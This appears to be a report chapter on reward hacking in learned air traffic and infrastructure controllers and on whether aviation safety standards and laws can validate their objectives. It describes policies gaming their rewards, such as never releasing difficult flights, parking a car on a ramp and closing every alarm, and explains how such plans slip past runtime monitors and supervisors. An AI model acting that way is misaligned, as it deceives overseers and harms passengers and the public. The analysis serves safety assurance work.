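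Controllers trusting automated tools too little is also a problem. Guleria, Tran and colleagues report in *A Machine Learning Framework for Predicting ATC Conflict Resolution Strategies* that controllers seldom rely on the conflict alerts they already have, and rarely use one planning aid because it raises so many false alarms and misses some real conflicts. They suggest that controllers would accept advice more readily if it resembled their own decisions. To test whether a program could learn a controller's preferences, they gave two controllers the same simulated conflicts. One moved whichever aircraft was farther from the crossing point in 432 of 612 cases, while the other moved the nearer one in 323 of 571. The program correctly predicted which aircraft each controller would move about 95% of the time.

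Advice in a familiar style could help controllers act faster on good recommendations, but could also make them less likely to question bad ones. The experiment did not test this, and two controllers are too few to show how most would react. The difference between the two also means that an unusual solution is not necessarily faulty, and a supervisor who rejected every strange-looking plan would reject many good ones.

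Mussi and colleagues recommend designs that keep people involved in decisions. For example, a program could let an operator try out alternatives and see their effects, instead of presenting one answer with an explanation. Operators would also see the results of their decisions, so they could learn when the program is reliable. These proposals are plausible, but Mussi and colleagues do not test them. A trial could insert known bad recommendations into simulated shifts and measure how many the controllers catch with each design. It should include plans that look good on the main display but cause harm elsewhere, since reward hacking would produce plans like these.

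Supervisors also need to see measures that the program is not optimising. If the program minimises average delay and the screen shows only that figure, a hacked plan will look excellent. A second display could show cancelled flights, the longest individual delays and the load on neighbouring sectors. Ideally a separate team would choose and calculate these figures, because at Dallas-Fort Worth the managers who classified errors had an interest in a low count.

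### Which errors each safeguard can catch

The three kinds of proxy error call for different protection.

| Safeguard | Wrong weights | Wrong concept | Wrong scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on average cost | Helps if the undervalued harm has its own limit, but can allow rare severe cases | Helps only if the limit uses a better measure than the reward does | Misses harm outside the area it measures |
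| Shield or runtime monitor | Can stop the worst outcomes, but may let the policy use up the safety margin | Misses harm that stays within the monitored limits | Misses harm outside the area it monitors |
| Supervisor with time to check | Unlikely to notice a small increase in risk | Can notice behaviour that is obviously wrong | Helps only if the supervisor can see the area affected |

A short cut that raises the chance of a loss of separation by 1 in 100,000 is a problem with the reward's weights. A limit on estimated risk can rule it out if the estimate is accurate, but a supervisor could watch thousands of these short cuts without seeing anything wrong.

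The car parked on the ramp is the opposite case. A collision monitor would not trigger, because a stationary car on an empty stretch of road is not about to hit anything. Someone watching the road would notice the problem within minutes. A detector that compares the policy with normal driving might also detect it, although the ones Pan and colleagues tested were unreliable.

Neither a separation monitor nor a controller watching the radar would detect the ten flights that never departed, because those aircraft are still on the ground. Staff at the departure airport would know about them immediately, so the operator needs a way to get their reports to whoever can overrule the program.

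## Standards, tests and laws for approving such systems

To use a learned controller, an operator has to persuade a regulator that the controller and its safeguards are safe enough. Engineers divide the evidence into verification, which checks that a system meets its requirements, and validation, which checks that the requirements are the right ones. A controller that hacks its reward can easily pass verification, so regulators depend largely on validation to catch it.

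### From a hazard to a line of code

Safety engineers begin by listing hazards. For a program that separates aircraft, one hazard is an instruction that turns one aircraft towards another. The engineers grade the worst likely effect of each hazard and decide how often they can tolerate it. In 2001 EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, published a five-class scale for grading these effects in a rule called ESARR 4.

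| Class | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accident | Mid-air collision |
| 2 | Serious incident | Separation falls below half the minimum, and nobody fully controls the situation |
| 3 | Major incident | Separation falls below half the minimum, but crews or controllers can recover |
| 4 | Significant incident | Workload rises, or separation falls slightly below the minimum |
| 5 | No immediate effect on safety | None |

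ESARR 4 set a numerical limit only for accidents, allowing air traffic management to contribute directly to at most 1.55 per 100 million flight hours. EU regulations have since replaced the rule, but the figure remains a useful benchmark.

The scale does not include delay by itself. The plan that never released ten flights would therefore fall into class 5, and a correct hazard analysis could leave it out.

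Engineers then turn the tolerable frequency into requirements. Suppose one in 1,000 incorrect turn instructions leads to a collision, because a controller or pilot usually notices the error. To stay within the ESARR 4 limit, the program may give such an instruction at most 1.55 times per 100,000 flight hours, and less often if other hazards count toward the same limit. The more a fault could contribute to an accident, the stricter the rules for developing the software.

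For air traffic software on the ground, many of those rules are in DO-278A, a standard that RTCA published in 2011. EUROCAE, RTCA's European counterpart, calls the same standard ED-109A. The standard has six assurance levels, from AL1 for the most critical software to AL6 for software with no effect on safety. Developers break each requirement into smaller ones until a programmer can write code for it, and they record the links in both directions so that they can find requirements with no code and code that no requirement calls for.

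DO-278A starts from the requirements for the whole system. One of its objectives is that "high-level requirements comply with system requirements". Other engineers, working under other standards, are responsible for judging whether the system requirements are right.

IEC 61508 has a similar role in industrial control. It covers electronic systems that perform a safety function, such as shutting down an overheating boiler, and grades them from safety integrity level 1 to level 4. At level 4, a function that operates continuously must fail dangerously less than once per 100 million hours. The 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct faults at levels 2 to 4. The standard requires a hazard analysis before design begins, but its validation is mainly a check that the finished system meets its safety specification.

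IEC 61508 also lets engineers leave the ordinary control system outside these requirements if separate equipment provides the safety function. If they do, they may not assume that the control system's rate of dangerous failures is below one per 100,000 hours. A utility could therefore rely on certified protective relays for safety and install a learned optimiser without anyone examining its reward. The relays would protect each line, but the optimiser could still leave the grid in a state where a single fault would make it collapse.

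Developers bring the evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The main claim might be that a program can safely separate up to 12 aircraft in a particular sector. Developers divide this claim into smaller ones until each is supported by a test, a calculation or an expert's review. NASA recommends that its projects keep AI out of safety-critical uses unless the appropriate authority has approved a safety case for it. A safety case can include a claim that the program has the right objective, but only if someone thinks to add it.

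### Why tracing fails for a learned policy

In ordinary software, the 5-mile minimum might appear in a line of code that compares a predicted distance with 5. An engineer can trace that line to the requirement. In a trained network, the same requirement influences thousands of numbers, which also affect how the program handles routes and turns.

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that people cannot interpret these numbers, so there is little to trace. Testers of ordinary software also measure how much of the code their tests have run, because untested code may hide an unwanted function. But every part of a neural network contributes to some degree to every answer, so a single test can reach 100% coverage without ruling out an unwanted function.

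Standards bodies and regulators accept this diagnosis. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), a presentation by the committee writing a new aviation standard, describes the detailed design of a learned model as "not directly traceable to functional needs". An AI study published by the UK nuclear regulator, ONR, includes a figure on the "lack of traceability of design intent".

Engineers could trace each requirement to a term in the reward. In Carvell and colleagues' air traffic program, the need to keep aircraft apart corresponds to the danger penalty, and the need to spare pilots corresponds to the instruction penalty. This tracing would have revealed that the reward had no term for delay. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, an assurance case study that uses Project Bluebird's simulator, lists three aims for the reward: following the route,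 keeping aircraft apart and avoiding excessive commands. A reviewer with such a list can ask why it omits the load on neighbouring sectors.

However, tracing each reward term to a requirement cannot establish that the terms are weighted correctly. The weights set how much of one goal the system may give up for another, and a requirement states only what the system must do. For example, Carvell and colleagues' danger penalty clearly comes from the need to keep aircraft separated, but it barely rises when the predicted distance drops just below the legal minimum.

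### How much testing would be enough

If nobody can trace the design, the obvious alternative is to test the finished program for long enough. For airliners, regulators expect failures that would be catastrophic to occur less than about once per billion flight hours. Suppose a system fails exactly that often on average. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is

P = e^(−T/1,000,000,000)

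To be 95% confident that the true rate is lower, engineers need a test long enough that this system would have only a 5% chance of passing. Setting P to 0.05 gives T = 1,000,000,000 × ln 20, or about 3 billion hours. The table shows the required test time for different rates.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | Using one system | Using 1,000 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days |
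| 1 per 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 per billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

A single failure during the longest test would raise the total to about 4.7 billion hours, even if the failure was bad luck. Retraining the program would restart the count, because it may behave differently afterward.

The ESARR 4 limit is less demanding, but still far beyond what any trial could demonstrate. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 1.55 accidents per 100 million flight hours takes about 190 million flight hours without an accident. A region with 15 million flight hours a year would need almost 13 years to accumulate them. That limit also covers air traffic management as a whole. If one program were allowed only a tenth of that rate, its trial would take ten times as long.

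In simulation, a thousand computers, each running 1,000 times faster than real time, could complete 3 billion hours of testing in about four months. But the result would apply to the simulator, and a policy may have performed well by exploiting the simulator's errors.

The calculation also depends on what the testers count as a failure. If they count only losses of separation, a program that never releases difficult flights could complete all 3 billion hours with a perfect record. More testing would not fix this, because it only makes the estimate of the chosen measure more precise.

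Regulators have long known that testing alone cannot establish such low rates, which is one reason standards such as DO-278A require so much evidence about how people designed the software. That evidence is weaker for a learned policy, and the tests it needs are no shorter.

### Europe's rules for machine learning in aviation

EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, has developed a substitute called learning assurance. In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, EASA asks developers to define the conditions in which a program will operate and show that their data covers them. Developers must also keep separate data for the final tests and estimate how well the program will handle cases that were not in its training data. A reviewer can then trace the data from its source to the finished model, much as a reviewer of ordinary software traces a requirement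 to the code.

EASA defines learning assurance as evidence that developers have corrected errors in the learning process, so that the result "satisfies the applicable requirements at a specified level of performance". This is verification, and a separate objective, DA-07, requires developers to "validate each of the requirements", which could include asking whether the program has the right aim. But EASA considers this step "covered by traditional system development methods". It suggests that experts review mainly whether the operating conditions are correct and complete and fit the program's functions.

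Issue 02 sorts AI into three levels. Level 1 assists people, Level 2 can act while a person keeps full oversight, and Level 3 has authority to decide and act with little or no supervision. The paper covers only the first two levels and leaves reinforcement learning for later. Even for supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples with known answers, EASA said it would initially reject air traffic software at assurance levels AL1, AL2 or AL3. A program that kept aircraft separated would probably need one of those assurance levels.

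In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning and Level 3. Comments closed on 12 August. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters, the draft treats the declared operating conditions as a "proxy" for traceability. Developers show that an output occurred within the conditions they designed for, instead of linking it to a requirement. This could catch a policy that meets unfamiliar traffic, but it would not catch the car that parked on the ramp, because its designers had planned for an ordinary merge.

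The same post describes a proposal to lower the required assurance level by one step if an AI system demonstrably makes operations safer overall. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures, and an EASA board would judge each case. The proposal has merit because conventional approval gives no credit for accidents that a system prevents. But it would reward developers for a high score on whatever measure of safety they presented, so the board would need a measure that the system had not optimised.

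EASA's concept papers are not law, but on 10 November 2025 it began formal rulemaking with NPA 2025-07, a proposal that contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation and a second proposal planned for 2026. The second is meant to connect the general specifications to existing aviation regulations, which under EASA's plan include those on air traffic management and ground equipment. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) listed the first proposal among its recent work but did not list a second.

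EASA told the trade publisher Halldale that the first proposal limits how critical an AI system may be and prohibits it from learning once in service. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that organisations would have to "define measurable performance indicators" and detect deviations from them. An organisation that chose average delay per departed flight would see no deviation if its program stopped releasing flights, because the indicator counts only flights that depart.

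### The joint standard and the American approach

US and European regulators hope to rely on a common technical standard, which SAE International, a US-based engineering society, calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. In August 2025 the committee drafting it was aiming to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's page for the working group, WG-114, still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

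The first version of the standard will cover only supervised learning that stops before the program enters service, leaving reinforcement learning for a later version. EUROCAE plans to publish an analysis by the end of June 2027 of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning. The 2025 draft allowed air traffic software up to AL3, a level that EASA's 2024 paper excludes, so a developer could follow the standard and still fail to get European approval.

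The draft is clearer about validation than EASA's paper is. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it as requiring developers to ensure that a learned component's requirements are "correct, complete, and suitable for their intended purpose", which would apply to a flawed objective. However, in its presentation the committee also calls safety in machine learning "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance", which is true only if performance measures what the system is meant to achieve.

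Validating a system trained by supervised learning is often manageable. If a program detects runways in camera images, for example, people can check its output for each image against the right answer. A policy that learns by trial and error has no such list of answers, and the designers' reward determines what counts as good, so validation has to cover the reward itself.

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance sets out a strategy but no detailed certification rules. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it tells developers to use existing methods unless these are clearly insufficient, and to start with low-risk uses. Initial approvals will go to programs that have finished learning.

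The FAA has already agreed on a method for approving one small neural network, which is part of a Collins Aerospace tool that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots. The network replaces a slower algorithm. Collins documented the data, training and test results, and the FAA accepted this kind of evidence as a way to meet its existing rules. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the tool is in the lowest category of software that can affect safety.

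This is useful evidence that existing procedures can accommodate a learned program, but it does not address the hardest question, because the network had an older algorithm to imitate. One characteristic the FAA wants developers to measure is precision, or how closely a model's output matches the "expected output specified in the modeling data". If the older algorithm gave too little weight to turbulence, a perfectly precise network would make the same mistake.

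Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos, of Delft University of Technology, argue that existing rules offer no adequate way to approve reinforcement learning in air transport, and they propose new requirements. EASA's proposed Issue 03 begins to address this in Europe, but it is still guidance. Neither EASA's 2025 proposal nor the first version of ED-324 would settle how to approve a system trained by reinforcement learning.

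### Guidance for power, water and other infrastructure

In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies from six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, voluntary guidance on using AI in the equipment and software that control physical processes. The agencies advise operators to understand AI's risks, assess whether they have a good reason to use it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight.

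The guidance describes several risks relevant to earlier examples, including false alarms that can distract operators and too much reliance on AI, which can leave them without the skills to run equipment by hand. It also covers model drift, in which a program becomes less accurate as conditions move away from its training data. Drift is a different problem from reward hacking, in which a policy can exploit a flaw from its first day in service.

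None of the four principles addresses whether the program has the right objective. The closest is the advice to assess "the specific business case", which could prompt an operator to ask what it wants from the program. For AI agents, the guidance suggests error-checking to keep outputs "within the expected bounds". The agent that closes every alarm as a duplicate would pass this check, because closing an alarm is a permitted output.

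NIST, the US standards institute, comes closer in its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), which is also voluntary. It asks organisations to document, among other things, "construct validation", a term from psychology for checking that a measure captures the idea it stands for. For a grid controller, this could mean testing whether a reward for spare line capacity tracks the risk of a blackout. NIST adapts the framework to particular sectors and technologies through documents called profiles, and a profile for critical infrastructure would be a natural place to specify what this test should involve.

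White House memorandum M-25-21 binds US federal agencies, including the FAA. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, the lawmakers who questioned SMART noted that the memorandum classes AI in "traffic control systems and other systems controlling physical transit" as high-impact. They wrote that this triggers testing before use, an impact assessment with independent review, and operator training. An agency can decide that a particular system is not high-impact, but it must record the decision in writing.

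The impact assessment must cover the AI's intended purpose and expected benefit. An independent reviewer could therefore ask whether minutes saved per rerouted flight is a good measure of what SMART is meant to achieve. But the memorandum does not specifically require evidence that the program's objective matches its purpose. It also does not apply to private utilities.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including safety components in road traffic management and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep records and make human oversight possible.

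The Act addresses objectives more directly than any other law or standard covered here. The technical documentation it requires must include "what the system is designed to optimise for" and a description of "the appropriateness of the performance metrics". Providers must also test against metrics "appropriate to the intended purpose". A company that sold a traffic program rewarded for average speed would have to document that objective and explain why its performance metrics were suitable.

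How much this achieves depends on who reads the explanation. The Act lets providers of infrastructure systems assess them before sale without an outside body, though national authorities can ask for the documents later. An honest explanation can also be wrong. Average speed, for example, looks like a sensible measure to anyone who has not seen what a policy does when trained to maximize it.

A company might also argue that its optimiser is not a safety component, which the Act defines partly as a component whose "failure or malfunctioning" endangers people or property. A program that hacks its reward does what its training encouraged, so the company could say it has not failed or malfunctioned. A court might well treat a dangerous result as a failure anyway, but the definition would be clearer if it included systems that do harm while working as built.

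These duties do not apply yet because an amendment postponed the high-risk rules, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The rules for infrastructure now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside products that already need safety approval start on 2 August 2028.

Most of the Act does not apply directly to equipment covered by EU aviation law. Article 108 instead requires aviation rules to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account, and EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response. Those requirements include a duty to document what a system optimises for. Whether an air traffic controller program will have to meet this duty therefore depends on how EASA writes and applies its rules.

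### Whether existing safety engineering already covers the problem

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that AI systems must be "certified to the same standards as any other system in civil aviation". It also believes that programs nobody can understand are unsuitable for safety-critical work.

This view has much in its favour. Requirements were sometimes wrong long before anyone trained a policy, which is why engineers developed validation. The developers of ACAS X, for example, found bad trade-offs in its cost function by examining the system's advice and comparing it with TCAS's.

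Engineers call a requirement "derived" if it arises during design and does not follow directly from a higher-level requirement. Under EASA's concept paper, developers should validate derived requirements and pass them to the people who assess safety. The weight that a reward gives to an alert or a minute of delay fits this definition. A regulator could therefore treat every such weight as a derived requirement and ask for evidence to support it, without waiting for a new law.

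The opposing view is that the usual validation methods do not work well on a reward. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, the analysis that preceded ED-324, set out to explain how and why existing standards "cannot be reliably used" for AI. Experts can read an ordinary requirement and judge whether it makes sense, but the effect of a reward depends on the rest of the formula and on how thoroughly the program optimises it. The small reward for silence in ACAS X looked harmless but probably made the system end some alerts too early.

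Approval at one stage may also give little assurance about the next. Pan and colleagues' policies parked the car on the ramp only when the networks were large enough, even though the reward was the same.

Conventional practice has missed errors simpler than reward hacking, including Boeing's reliance on a single sensor. When regulators list gaps in current standards, they also tend to name problems other than reward hacking. For example, the UK CAA's *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* finds that existing aircraft specifications do not adequately cover explainability and ethics.

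The evidence favours a position between the two. Safety engineering already requires someone to check whether the requirements are right, so regulators do not need a new principle. But they have no agreed standard for what evidence would show that a reward function is right. An expert's opinion of the formula is not enough, because people tend to discover its flaws only when they see what an optimiser does with it.

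A regulator could ask developers to optimize policies as far as their computers allow and report the results on measures chosen by someone else and not included in the reward. Developers would repeat the test whenever they enlarged the network, trained it for longer or gave it new commands. They could also search for policies that score well on the reward and badly on the other measures, as the developers of ACAS X searched for likely collisions. For harms such as delay, which aviation's severity scale leaves out, an economic or consumer regulator might have to set the measures.

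Researchers have started to adapt safety cases to reinforcement learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) turns AMLAS, an existing method for building safety arguments about machine learning, into a repeated process for policies trained by reward. Its example is a wheeled vehicle that must reach a target without hitting anything. People can easily agree on what that vehicle should do, but air traffic controllers, airlines and passengers may want different things from the same sector of airspace.
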